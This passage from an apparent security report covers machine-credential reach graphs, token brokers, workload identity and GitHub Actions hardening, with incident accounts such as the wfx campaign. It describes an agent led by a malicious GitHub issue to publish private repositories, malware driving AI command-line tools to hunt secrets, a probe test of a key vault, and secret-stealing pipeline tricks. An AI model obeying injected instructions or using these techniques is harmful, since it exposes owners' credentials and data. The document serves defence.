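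Sysdig (2025) reports averages of 41,605 service accounts and 915 users, or about 45 to one. Its claim that machine identities outnumber humans "40,000 to 1" is therefore wrong.

All of these figures come from companies that sell security products, or from research they paid for, and larger numbers help them sell those products. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show whether a particular organisation had found all its credentials. Comparing issuers' lists, search results and access logs is a much better check.

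### Drawing the graph and computing reach

The storage and scope fields are enough to compute what each credential can reach. The calculation uses a directed graph, in which connections run one way, with a point for every credential and every system. An arrow runs from a credential to each system it opens, and from a system to each credential that someone in control of it could read, use or create. The direction matters because a runner, for example, may have access to the production cluster when the cluster gives no access back to the runner.

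A credential's reach is the set of systems that can be reached from it by following the arrows. A program can find this set by starting a list with only that credential, adding everything its arrows point to, then everything those points lead to, and continuing until a round adds nothing new. The systems on the final list are the credential's reach, and counting them gives its size. The program never needs to visit a point twice, so it works even when arrows form a loop, and it runs quickly for many thousands of credentials.

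Some steps need two credentials at once. LiteLLM's release, for example, needed tokens from two engineers. An ordinary arrow from either token would overstate what that token can do alone, so the graph should have a separate "release" point that is added to the list of what can be reached only when both tokens are already on it. An owner's token that can switch off the approval rule needs its own arrow straight to the release.

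A single credential can reach thousands of systems. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw that exposed an over-privileged token at Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers. The token let them run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers, which gave access to the keys of thousands of customers.

### An invented deployment

Suppose an organisation runs an agent platform that proposes code changes, and someone leaks the platform's master key. The platform, like LiteLLM's, stores a GitHub token with the owner's rights. Each row of the table shows one round of the calculation.

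| Round | What the attacker now has | What it opens | Systems reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The master key | Agent platform | 1 |
| 2 | The owner-level token on the platform | Code repositories | 2 |
| 3 | Control of the pipeline's instructions | Runner | 3 |
| 4 | The runner's role, its standing permissions in the cloud | Production cluster | 4 |
| 5 | The secrets in the cluster | Customer database and AI gateway | 6 |
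| 6 | The gateway's access to its records | Stored traces of prompts, answers and tool calls | 7 |

The master key reaches seven systems, although its settings page would list only the agent platform. The owner-level token could be replaced with one that can open pull requests on a single repository but can't merge them or change or trigger workflows, the automated jobs that the runner carries out. The calculation would then stop after the second round, with only the platform and that repository on the list. The master key would be just as exposed as before, but it could no longer reach the other five systems or the other repositories.

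A token with no explicit permission to run workflows could still trigger one, because many pipelines start automatically when someone opens a pull request. The result of two holds only if a person has to approve the run first and notices any malicious change, which no graph can guarantee.

The narrower token also does not help against an attacker who starts somewhere else. The runner's role still reaches the cluster, the database, the gateway and the traces. A malicious package that runs inside the pipeline, as the compromised Trivy scanner did at LiteLLM in March, would start with that role. Each credential therefore needs its own calculation, and the most powerful ones are the natural place to begin. There may be few of them. Veza reported in its 2026 study that 0.01% of non-human identities controlled 80% of cloud permissions. Permissions are only a rough guide to reach, though, since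 a token with few of them may still give access to a runner.

### What an incomplete list hides

If every entry on the list is correct, a missing credential can make the computed reach smaller than the actual reach but never larger, so a small result is less reassuring than it looks.

In the deployment with the narrower token, the agent has to read the repository, including its history, to propose changes. If an old commit contains a working key to the production cluster and nobody searched the history, the graph will omit that key and show a reach of two. An attacker who finds the key can also reach the cluster, the database, the gateway and the traces, so the true reach is six. The four uncounted systems include the one with the customer data.

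Suppliers can create similar gaps. GitGuardian describes how, in October 2025, attackers took 28,000 repositories from a server used by Red Hat's consulting business, affecting about 800 organisations. The stolen reports on customer projects contained keys, database credentials and network settings. A customer could not have found those copies by searching its own systems.

Other arrows are missing because they involve no stored secret. Anyone who can submit a complaint may be able to use indirect prompt injection to operate the tools of the agent that reads it, so the graph needs an arrow from the complaint form to the agent. It also needs an arrow from each installed skill to every credential it could read on its machine.

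Working backwards from the customer database can help a team find what its inventory is missing. The team lists every account that can log in and traces each one to the places where its credential is stored. If an account has been active in the past month and nobody can say which program uses it, the inventory isn't finished.

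## Choosing how machine credentials are issued, stored and limited

Once a team knows which credentials give the most access, it can start replacing them with ones that are harder to steal or less useful if stolen. The table lists the four usual ways to give a program a credential, from weakest to strongest protection against theft.

| Method | What it costs | What it stops | What it leaves open |
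|---|---|---|---|
| Static key in a file or environment variable | Almost nothing | Outsiders who never see a copy | Anyone who finds a copy can use it until someone revokes the key |
| Static key in a secret store | Running the store, and outages when it fails | Copies scattered through code and settings files | The program still receives a key that works from anywhere |
| Short-lived token from a workload identity | Setup at both ends, and support from the service being called | Theft of stored keys, and late use of stolen tokens | A thief who acts before the token expires, or who controls the program |
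| Token bound to a cryptographic key | Support in both the program and the service, and safe storage for the key | Use of a copied token | An attacker who can make the machine sign requests |

The ranking covers only theft. A credential's scope is a separate decision and often a more important one. LiteLLM's agent platform would probably have been safer with a static key that could only propose changes to one repository than with a key-bound token that had the owner's rights.

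### Keys in files and in secret stores

Static keys are popular because they take minutes to set up. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes them as often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. Many teams keep the key out of the source code by putting it in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. But anything the program launches normally inherits the variable, and other software running under the same account can often read it. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of build tools, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that the malware also ran the AI command-line tools it found there to search for secrets.

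A secret store encrypts keys, limits which programs can fetch them, records each fetch and gives the team one place to change a key. A program that fetches a static bearer key still holds it in memory, so malware on the same machine can copy the key and use it elsewhere for months. The program also has to prove its identity to the store, and if it does so with a password in a file, anyone who reads that file can fetch everything the program can.

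Credential stores are attractive targets too. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to the secrets of applications on its Spaces service and advised affected users to replace them. The disclosure doesn't establish that anyone took or used every secret, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, but customers still had to treat their keys as exposed.

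A team that moves a key from a file into a store should issue a new key and revoke the old one, because forgotten copies of the old one may remain elsewhere.

### Exchanging a workload identity for a token

A program with a workload identity has no long-lived key to store. Suppose an AI gateway running on a Kubernetes cluster has to call a model in the organisation's cloud account. The exchange goes as follows.

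1. Beforehand, an administrator tells the cloud's token service which cluster to trust as an issuer of identities, which program name to accept and which role that program may use. The token service needs only the cluster's public keys, so nobody has to copy a secret.
2. When the gateway starts, the cluster checks evidence of what it is, such as the machine it runs on and the service account assigned to it. This check is called attestation.
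3. The cluster gives the gateway a signed identity document. It states the gateway's name, the service the document is meant for (its "audience") and an expiry time.
4. The gateway sends the document to the token service.
5. The token service verifies the signature, audience and expiry, and compares the name with the administrator's rule.
6. If everything matches, the token service returns an access token with the role's permissions and its own expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes away.
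7. The gateway attaches the token to its calls and repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, covers attestation and the identity document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes SPIFFE documents that are valid for minutes and carry a readable name, such as one for a company's procurement agent. (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also proposes what an agent's token should contain, which matters more for limiting misuse than for preventing theft.)

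Ganesan explains that OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens lets a token carry two identities, a "subject" on whose behalf the call is made and an "actor" that makes it. If a caseworker asks an agent to open a ticket, the token can name the caseworker as subject and the agent as actor. The ticketing system can then log both, which it couldn't do if the agent had used the caseworker's password.

The rule in step 1 is the easiest part to get wrong. GitHub, for example, signs identity documents for the pipelines of all its customers. If an administrator sets a cloud account to accept any document signed by GitHub, without naming a repository, strangers' pipelines can obtain tokens for that account. Package registries use the same kind of exchange to accept releases without a stored publishing key, so they need equally exact rules.

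The method also works only if the service being called accepts identities from an outside issuer. If it doesn't, someone still has to keep a static key for it, preferably in a secret store that programs access with their workload identities. Ganesan adds that workload identity is poorly suited to developers' laptops. A laptop usually has no cloud platform to verify the identity of the programs it runs.

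### Binding the token to a key

The token from the exchange is normally still a bearer token, and it can leak through a log or an error message. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, makes a leaked copy useless. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The token service writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For every call, the program signs a new proof that covers the address it is calling and the time. The receiving service accepts the token only if the proof comes from the matching private key, which someone who found the token in a log doesn't have.

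The benefit depends on where the private key is stored. If the program keeps it in an ordinary file beside the token, malware can copy both. A hardware security chip can hold a key that no software can extract, but an attacker on the machine may still get the chip to sign requests. The attacker then has to work through that machine and loses access when the defenders disconnect it.

NIST recommends DPoP as a defence against many kinds of token theft. In September, it published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Adoption is the main obstacle. Ganesan notes that MCP's current authorisation rules default to bearer tokens and don't specify where a client should keep its keys.

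### How much a shorter lifetime helps

If an organisation replaces a key every 90 days, a stolen copy can stay useful 8,640 times as long as a stolen token that lasts 15 minutes. The table assumes that theft is equally likely at any moment in the credential's life.

| | Key replaced every 90 days | Token lasting 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a stolen copy works | 90 days | 15 minutes |
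| Average time a stolen copy works | 45 days | 7.5 minutes |
| Chance that it still works after 10 seconds | Almost 100% | 98.9% |
| Chance that it still works after 4.5 hours | 99.8% | 0% |
| Access for an attacker who controls the host for 30 days | 30 days, then up to 90 more | 30 days, then up to 15 minutes more |

The 10-second figure comes from hrbrmstr's decoy keys, and the 4.5-hour figure comes from the aftermath of LiteLLM's October release. A 15-minute token stolen right after that release would have expired before the first known tests, but a short lifetime does little to stop a thief who acts within seconds. It still limits the bill, because at $100,000 a day, a rate that Google's worst cases exceeded, 15 minutes of stolen model use costs about $1,000.

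Neither arrangement stops an attacker who stays on the host. When the organisation replaces the 90-day key, it delivers the new one to the same machine, where the attacker reads it. When the 15-minute token expires, the attacker requests another in the program's name. The short-lived token helps once the defenders remove the intruder, because the last stolen token expires within minutes, while a copied key may work for another three months. This advantage is lost if the program obtains its tokens with a long-lived secret kept on disk, because the attacker can copy that secret too.

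Replacing keys on a schedule also disables those that somebody forgot to revoke, a benefit that security teams tend to undervalue. A 90-day schedule would have disabled LiteLLM's leaked master key by 25 August at the latest, 46 days before the attacker used it.

Few organisations keep to such a schedule. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals worldwide for its 2026 report on identity threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 92% said their organisations fail to rotate machine credentials on a 90-day cycle, 59% rotate fewer than half of them each quarter, and 15% don't know their rate. If the last two groups don't overlap, about a quarter of organisations rotate at least half their credentials every quarter, so the 92% must include some that rotate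 half or more of their credentials but not all. SANS also found that 76% of organisations had seen growth in machine identities, which the magazine's headline misreports as a 76% increase in the number of identities.

ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that respondents often put off rotation because they feared a changed credential would break a service account and cause downtime. That fear is reasonable when credentials change once a quarter and nobody remembers every program that uses them. Workload identity makes renewal routine. If a program renews its token every 15 minutes and someone breaks the renewal, the program will fail soon afterward, while that person probably still remembers what they changed.

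### Keeping the key away from the agent

Agents complicate the choice because anything an agent can read may end up in its output. An agent with a key in its prompt or environment can print the key in a conversation, write it into code or send it to an attacker whose instructions it has read. Chen and colleagues found that agent skills often leak keys through careless debugging lines, with no attacker involved.

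People also give agents their own passwords and keys. The agent then has all of its user's access, and the logs show only the user. In its March response to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, called this practice the most pressing threat. NIST warns that an agent can even request credentials through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets it ask its user questions partway through a task. The protocol's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information.

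The alternative to giving the agent a key is a broker, a separate service that holds the key and makes the authenticated call. The agent specifies a connection and a request, such as "GitHub" and "list the open issues". The broker adds the key, sends the request to GitHub and returns the answer without the key. A planted instruction to reveal the key fails because the agent never had it, and a malicious skill that searches the agent's files won't find it.

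This protection works only if the broker is isolated from the agent. If both run under the same account on the same machine, an agent that can execute commands may be able to read the broker's memory or settings. The agent also has to identify itself to the broker, and if it does so with a long-lived bearer token, anyone who steals the token can make calls through the broker. The broker should therefore accept only short-lived tokens, and only from the place where the agent runs. Because the broker holds many keys, it needs the same protection as an AI gateway.

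#### A test of one broker

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and four colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the product's sandbox, the closed environment where agents' code runs, and looked for ways to see or misuse the keys the broker was supposed to hide.

One experiment used a connection to GitHub and the other a connection to FRED, an economic data service. Together they included 16 probes in seven categories, each with an expected result the researchers had set in advance. The code searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where credentials are often stored. It sent requests to three "echo" services, websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a key. It also called services unrelated to the connection and tried to get cloud credentials from the addresses where Amazon's and Google's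 machines normally find them.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The code made a successful authenticated call to GitHub without having the key, and no key appeared anywhere else. For example, OpenAI's service rejected a call for lack of authentication while the GitHub connection was active.

The FRED connection never worked. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the vault was configured to send it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. The researchers disclose this as a harmless configuration error, and it isn't counted among the 16 results. But without one successful call, the FRED test can't show that the vault was attaching a key to anything, so the absence of leaks there is weak evidence. The GitHub test is better evidence because its authenticated call succeeded.

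Sixteen probes of two connections can show that the basic design works, but not that it resists a determined attacker. The researchers searched for recognisable token formats, so they could have missed others. They didn't test a compromised destination or redirects, which might carry a key to another site. They also didn't examine how the vault encrypts its keys, who can administer it or whether its logs are complete.

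### How an agent can misuse a key it never sees

A broker adds the key to any request it is configured to accept, regardless of who influenced the agent to make it. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which an attacker posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, then read private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. Hiding the token behind a broker would not have prevented this, because the attacker didn't need the token.

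Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, rating likelihood and impact from one to five and multiplying the two. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and an over-privileged connection from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' opinions, not measurements, but they are more credible because a company selling a vault reported that it helped so little with over-privileged connections.

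*Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that a valid credential doesn't make a particular use of it safe. It cites the example of a withdrawal protocol in which a program with a valid identity still needs separate permission for each withdrawal, based on independent checks of that withdrawal's purpose and effects.

#### Narrower scopes

In the GitHub case, one token covered every repository the user could open. If it had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had no private data to publish. NIST points out that changing to a modern authorisation system doesn't by itself narrow access, because administrators can grant broad roles there too. The broker can apply its own rules to actions that the provider's scopes can't separate. It might allow reading but not deleting, limit access to one customer's records, or cap access at twenty records an hour. Ordinary code has to enforce these rules,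 since a planted instruction can make a model ignore them.

The scope can also change with the task. A Cloud Security Alliance article describes a broker that issues a new token each time an agent starts a job. The broker first checks the request against the most the application may ever grant, and the token covers only that job and that running copy of the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that the token specify the person behind the task, the permitted tools and kinds of action, the destinations to which the agent may send data, a budget and an expiry time. An agent summarising a customer's complaint could then read only that customer's record and could not send anything to an outside address.

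Agents that hand work to other agents need limits on the whole group. Suppose an agent may read 100 customer records and starts ten helpers, each with the same limit. Together the helpers can read 1,000 records without any of them exceeding its limit. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that permissions only shrink as agents pass them on, and that helpers draw on one shared allowance. Withdrawing one authorisation from a shared agent may not end its access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which such an agent keeps its access as long as anyone else's authorisation for it is still valid. This avoids interrupting other teams' work, but an administrator who wants to stop the agent has to find and withdraw every authorisation.

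Even a narrowly scoped credential can allow harm if the task needs powerful permissions. For example, an agent that reads customer records and writes tickets can copy a record into a ticket that the wrong person can see.

#### Approval of single actions

A person can approve each of the most damaging actions before the broker sends it. Kenney and colleagues would require this for actions including money transfers, deletion, publication outside the organisation, permission changes and bulk exports. In the GitHub case, a person would have seen a request to publish private files in a public place. The approval should cover the exact action, including its target and content, because approval to "use GitHub" would also have allowed the theft.

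People stop reading approval requests if they come too often. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make the prompts stop. *Access Control for Agentic AI* treats this fatigue itself as a security flaw and recommends that every prompt show the consequence of the action and a less intrusive alternative. Narrow scopes reduce the number of prompts because the broker can reject forbidden requests without asking anyone. According to the SANS survey, nearly four in ten organisations use human approval for agents' actions, and ITPro reports that no single safeguard, whether approvals, sandboxes or audit trails, is used by more than 40%.

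### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan, an independent researcher, published a design in November 2026 that combines many of these measures. Ganesan starts from five incidents in 2025 and 2026, including the Nx and GitHub cases, and identifies four classes of failure.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent and the software around it can read credentials that work from anywhere | Keys that stay in secure hardware, with a separate key for each service |
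| Controls inside the agent | Text that takes over the agent can also switch off its safeguards | A separate program that enforces the limits |
| Over-broad scope | Credentials allow more than the task requires, for longer than it takes | A signed list of permitted actions with an expiry date |
| Missing attribution | Services can't tell an agent from its user, and nothing links an action to the person who authorised it | Signed records that link each action to that person's authorisation |

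The design is modeled on the passkey, a replacement for passwords in which a phone or computer holds a different private key for each website. The browser determines which site a passkey applies to, so a convincing fake site can't obtain a usable login. Agents can't use passkeys directly because a person must confirm each login.

In Ganesan's version, a program called the authenticator holds the keys outside the agent. The software that launches the agent uses the live connection to identify the service for the authenticator, so the agent can't misstate which service it is connected to. A person uses an ordinary passkey to sign a "mandate", which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and the mandate's expiry date. For routine calls, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs, and the service issues a short-lived, key-bound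 token. For an action that needs fresh approval, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's phone, and the person's approval works only once.

Ganesan argues that a broker like Corvic's handles part of the first problem, but that the secrets inside it are still bearer tokens, which anyone who breaks into the broker can copy and use. Hardware-held keys would prevent this copying, but Ganesan acknowledges that they wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a service that its mandate allows.

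Nobody has built a full version yet. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two, but the design was drawn up in response to those incidents, so it is likely to do well against them. Ganesan also assumes that the services involved accept the new method. A developer with one old token left on disk would still have lost it to the Nx malware. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine can defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature, and Ganesan doesn't yet know whether people would read the approval requests carefully. Mandates and approvals would also fail if a stolen administrator credential could be used to change a service's rules, as the owner's token could at LiteLLM.

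Most of the components already exist, including passkeys, token exchange, DPoP and security chips, so an organisation can adopt some of the ideas now. Separate credentials for each agent and service, enforced outside the agent, would have reduced the damage in most of the five incidents without any new protocol.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, used *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to ask the public what should count as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether its identity should be fixed or change with each task. The August post drew on the replies and promised another post on principles for agent identity. Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

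According to the August post, each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. An agent that exists for a few minutes should not have a credential that lasts for months. Tokens should be narrow in scope and valid only for the intended service. NIST says organisations can do all of this with existing standards.

NIST was less certain in August about where agents should run. It expected people to keep running them on their own computers, often with all of the user's permissions, and advised confining them to a sandbox. It had no standard for how often an agent should ask for approval. Consumers' agents were the hardest case, because a company has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. If a customer has given an agent a password, the company may not be able to tell whether the customer or the agent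 is logging in.

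## Protecting build and release pipelines

A pipeline that signs in with a workload identity has no stored key to steal, but anyone who can change its instructions can still request tokens in its name and take any secrets it does store. Protecting a pipeline therefore mostly means controlling who can change those instructions and limiting what a changed version can access. The examples come from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, which attackers abused on a large scale in the autumn of 2026.

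### Why permission to edit a workflow is permission to read secrets

GitHub Actions runs workflow files stored in the repository with the code. When someone pushes a commit, the runner normally uses the workflow file in that commit, as GitHub (2026) explained when it announced new controls on who can start a run. Anyone with write access can therefore push a branch with an edited workflow that copies out the secrets before anyone reviews it, as LiteLLM's attacker did.

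Anyone with write access to a GitHub repository has read access to all the secrets configured in it, according to GitHub's security guidance, even though the settings page never displays their values. GitHub tries to redact secrets in run logs, but this depends largely on finding an exact match, so a workflow can expose a secret by encoding it before printing it.

A graph of credentials needs an arrow from every account that can write to a repository to every secret stored there. Those secrets often give access to cloud accounts. SC Media's *GitHub tokens used to breach cloud environments* cites a Wiz finding that 73% of organisations keep cloud credentials in GitHub Actions secrets. Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks* describes several incidents in which attackers used leaked tokens with ordinary developer permissions to move from the victim's code to its cloud accounts.

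An organisation can protect important secrets by moving them into an "environment", a named deployment target, such as production, with its own secrets and rules. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, only jobs that name the environment can use its secrets. If the environment has required reviewers, a job cannot access those secrets until one of the reviewers approves it. Administrators can also limit the environment to certain branches and stop people from approving their own runs.

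An assessor should read these settings closely. If an environment is limited to protected branches but the repository has none, every branch can deploy to it. Administrators can bypass the rules unless someone turns that option off. In private repositories, required reviewers are available only on GitHub's Enterprise plan, so a smaller company has to pay for an upgrade or rely on branch limits.

In June, GitHub announced controls, then in public preview, that let an administrator decide which people, apps and events may start workflows. A contributor can then have write access without being able to start workflows. An "evaluate" mode shows which runs a rule would have blocked, so a team can find the jobs it would break before enforcing it. In March, GitHub (2026) described plans to tie secrets to particular workflows or branches, so that a modified workflow would not receive them.

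### Five weaknesses and the settings that close them

| Weakness | Setting | Cost | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows that run outsiders' code with secrets present | Ban the `pull_request_target` event, or upgrade the checkout step to version 7 | Jobs that need secrets to test outsiders' changes have to be redesigned | Search workflow files for `pull_request_target`, `issue_comment` and `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` |
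| Third-party steps named by a movable tag | Require a full commit identifier for every step | Someone has to keep the identifiers up to date | See whether the organisation enforces the policy, and whether each identifier comes from the original project and not a copy |
| Long-lived runners shared between jobs | Use GitHub's own runners, or "just-in-time" runners that accept one job | Automation to supply a clean machine each time | Leave a harmless file in one test job and look for it in the next |
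| Default tokens with write access | Make the default read-only and grant more to individual jobs | Some jobs fail until someone grants what they need | Read "Workflow permissions" in the organisation's and repository's settings, then search for files that request more |
| Administrators who can bypass branch rules | Turn on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" | Urgent fixes wait for a second person | Read the rule, the list of people who can push directly, and the audit log of rule changes |

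#### Outsiders' code

Outside contributors usually propose changes to an open-source project from their own copy of the repository, called a fork. A workflow started by the `pull_request` event tests these changes without access to the project's secrets. A workflow started by `pull_request_target` can access the secrets, because some legitimate jobs need them. If that workflow downloads and runs a contributor's code, the contributor can use it to steal the secrets.

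Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* describes an attacker who, starting in March 2026, opened well over 500 malicious pull requests looking for this mistake and compromised at least two npm packages. Wiz attributes the low success rate partly to the attacker's misunderstanding of GitHub's security model, so a more competent attacker could succeed more often. Makari's *Shai Hulud Attacks Persist Through GitHub Actions Vulnerabilities* reports that the second Shai-Hulud wave entered the AsyncAPI, PostHog and Postman projects through weaknesses in workflows.

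In June, GitHub (2026) changed its checkout step, which most workflows use to download code, to block the common forms of this mistake. On 16 July it extended the change to older versions. Workflows that name the step by a major version, such as v4, received the fix automatically, but those pinned to an exact version need an upgrade. The fix doesn't cover workflows that download the code with another tool or start when someone comments on an issue. Teams that need the old behaviour can set `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

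Text from outsiders can be as dangerous as their code. If a workflow pastes a pull request's title into a command, a crafted title can change what the command does. GitHub recommends passing the title as a variable so that the command treats it as data. Trend Micro reports that in 2026 an attacker used a similar script injection to start the release pipeline of elementary-data, a Python package, and publish a malicious version.

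An attacker who gets into a harmless test job may still reach a release job through the cache that workflows share. Since June, less trusted workflows on GitHub can read that cache but not write to it.

#### Movable tags

Workflows consist largely of ready-made steps, called actions, that other people maintain. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag such as "v4", and whoever controls the action's repository can move that tag to different code. The attackers who compromised Trivy in March redirected 76 of the 77 release tags of its GitHub action to malicious code, according to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*. That code ran before the real scanner, so the workflows seemed to finish normally.

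Pinning an action to a full commit identifier keeps that action's code from changing, but it doesn't pin other actions that it calls by movable tags. GitHub acknowledged this problem in its March plans and proposed a lock file that also covers the nested actions. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, doesn't send security alerts about actions pinned to a commit. It can still propose newer versions, so a team that pins its actions should leave those proposals switched on.

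#### Shared runners

GitHub's own runners give each job a clean virtual machine and then discard it. An organisation that runs jobs on its own machines, perhaps because it tests models on its own GPUs, has to arrange this itself. Otherwise malware from one job can stay on the machine and collect secrets from later jobs. GitHub warns that even in a private repository, anyone who can read the code can generally propose a change that runs on a self-hosted runner. Anyone can read a public repository, so GitHub advises almost never using self-hosted runners for one.

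Destroying the machine after each job isn't sufficient for an ordinary self-hosted runner, which may accept a second job before that happens. A just-in-time runner accepts at most one job, but it still needs a clean machine because reused hardware can hold data from an earlier job. Separate groups of runners for testing and release also limit how far an intrusion can spread. Environments can't replace these groups because they don't isolate jobs on self-hosted runners, even when a job's secrets require approval.

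#### Default tokens

GitHub gives every workflow a temporary token for its own repository. By default, this token used to have write access. GitHub (2023) made the default read-only for new organisations but did not change it for existing ones. A new organisation under an existing enterprise account inherits the enterprise's setting, so it can still have the old default. In a later post about a checking tool, GitHub reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access without needing it.

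Changing the default reduces what a malicious step can do to the repository, but it doesn't protect the cloud keys and publishing tokens supplied to the same job. The settings page also has an option that lets workflows create and approve pull requests. It should be off unless a team needs it, because a compromised workflow may be able to use it to approve its own changes.

#### Administrators

GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that branch rules don't apply to a repository's administrators by default. SpecterOps, a security company, separates these rules into those about merging, such as required reviews, and those about who may push to a branch. The setting in the table enforces only the merging rules on administrators, so they can still push to a branch that restricts who may push.

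Another gap is that, by default, anyone with write access can set the results of required status checks, the tests that must pass before a merge. An administrator can close this gap by naming the one app whose results count.

Anyone with administrator rights can still switch the rules off, as the attacker did at LiteLLM with the owner's token. The remedy is to keep administrator rights out of tokens used for everyday work and to raise an alarm when anyone changes a rule.

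### The wfx campaign of November 2026

On 10 November, an attacker began using a large stock of stolen GitHub tokens to plant wfx, a program that steals pipeline secrets. The attacker didn't exploit a flaw in GitHub. For each repository, the attacker first opened a harmless-looking pull request to test whether the token could write there. Where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it, the attacker then pushed wfx, let the pipeline run it, reversed the change and deleted the record of the run, usually all within a minute.

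The usual figures for the wfx-loot campaign come from the security company Aikido, which counted the accounts that had opened test pull requests and the repositories that had received them (*wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*). Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports totals of 4,837 accounts and 61,764 repositories. The CI secret stealer ran in at least 1,835 of those repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

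Headlines about tens of thousands of infected repositories are misleading, because the larger number counts attempts. The code is known to have run in about 3% of the repositories targeted. That figure is a minimum, because the attacker deleted the evidence and outside researchers can't see private repositories, for which the program has its own settings. Both counts come from the campaign's first days. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that a separate GitHub search on the morning of 12 November returned more than 63,000 test pull requests, with new ones appearing every few minutes. StepSecurity estimates that the attacker pushed the stealer to thousands of repositories.

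About one in six of the test pull requests went to a repository that the compromised account didn't own, so one developer's compromised token can expose an employer's or a friend's project. StepSecurity traced 173 of the requests to tokens issued to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company, but found no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io. An inventory of GitHub credentials should therefore cover the apps that people have connected to their accounts as well as the tokens they created.

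The program stole cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools, including tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. It forged passing status checks to get around branch rules, and it changed settings in Amazon and Azure accounts so that the attacker could get back in even after the victim replaced every key. Most of the test pull requests were still open when the researchers counted them, so a team can search for their title, "docs: dependency audit notes". A gap in pipeline run numbers just after a suspicious commit probably means that the program ran and someone deleted the record.

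#### Two other campaigns

Two other campaigns against GitHub Actions, GhostAction and Gheist, were active in October, and news reports make them easy to confuse with wfx. For example, *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes the October wave of GhostAction, not wfx, which began the day after the article appeared. The GhostAction counts below come from *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026), and the Gheist counts come from *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (IntelFusions, 2026).

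| Campaign | Period counted | Accounts | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, first count | 31 August to 30 September | 373 users and organisations | 772 public repositories that received the malicious workflow |
| GhostAction, second count | 7 to 9 October | Over 500 | Tens of thousands of repositories that received it |
| Gheist | From 15 September to late October | Over 850 | More than 13,500 planted branches, many of which never ran |
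| wfx | From 10 November | 4,837 | 61,764 repositories tested, at least 1,835 in which the code ran |

Adding these numbers would count some victims twice. Accounts hit by GhostAction were much more likely than others to be hit by wfx, and in more than 100 repositories the wfx attacker placed the stealer inside GhostAction's own files. But Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns. Old stolen tokens could explain the overlap, since several attackers may hold copies of the same token.

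The campaigns also tested a protection that GitHub (2026) introduced on 28 July. GitHub now holds suspicious runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them in a signed-in browser session, which a thief with only a token can't do. Every public Gheist run that Wiz checked was on hold. But the protection doesn't cover private repositories, where Gheist did run, and it failed to stop some GhostAction and wfx runs. The wfx attacker often hid the program in workflows and scripts that the project already used, which may have made it harder to spot, but GhostAction added a new file, as Gheist did.

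Network blocking had mixed results too. The wfx attacker switched from dedicated servers to the messaging service Telegram on 12 November, so lists of known bad addresses stopped working within two days. A list of permitted destinations would have worked better. GitHub is testing a firewall for its runners that logs outgoing connections, and plans to add blocking later. Blocking would still miss Gheist's method, in which the workflow prints encoded secrets to its own log and the attacker downloads the log from GitHub.

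### What signatures and build records prove

Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing key that attackers look for in a pipeline. The project tells a package registry, such as PyPI or npm, which pipeline may publish its package, and the pipeline gets a short-lived token through the exchange described earlier. A signature and a provenance attestation (a signed record of the source code and pipeline that produced a package) let users check where a file came from.

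SLSA, an open specification for supply-chain security, grades these records by how hard they are to falsify. Its lowest grade, Build L0, has no requirements. SLSA's *Build* describes the other three grades.

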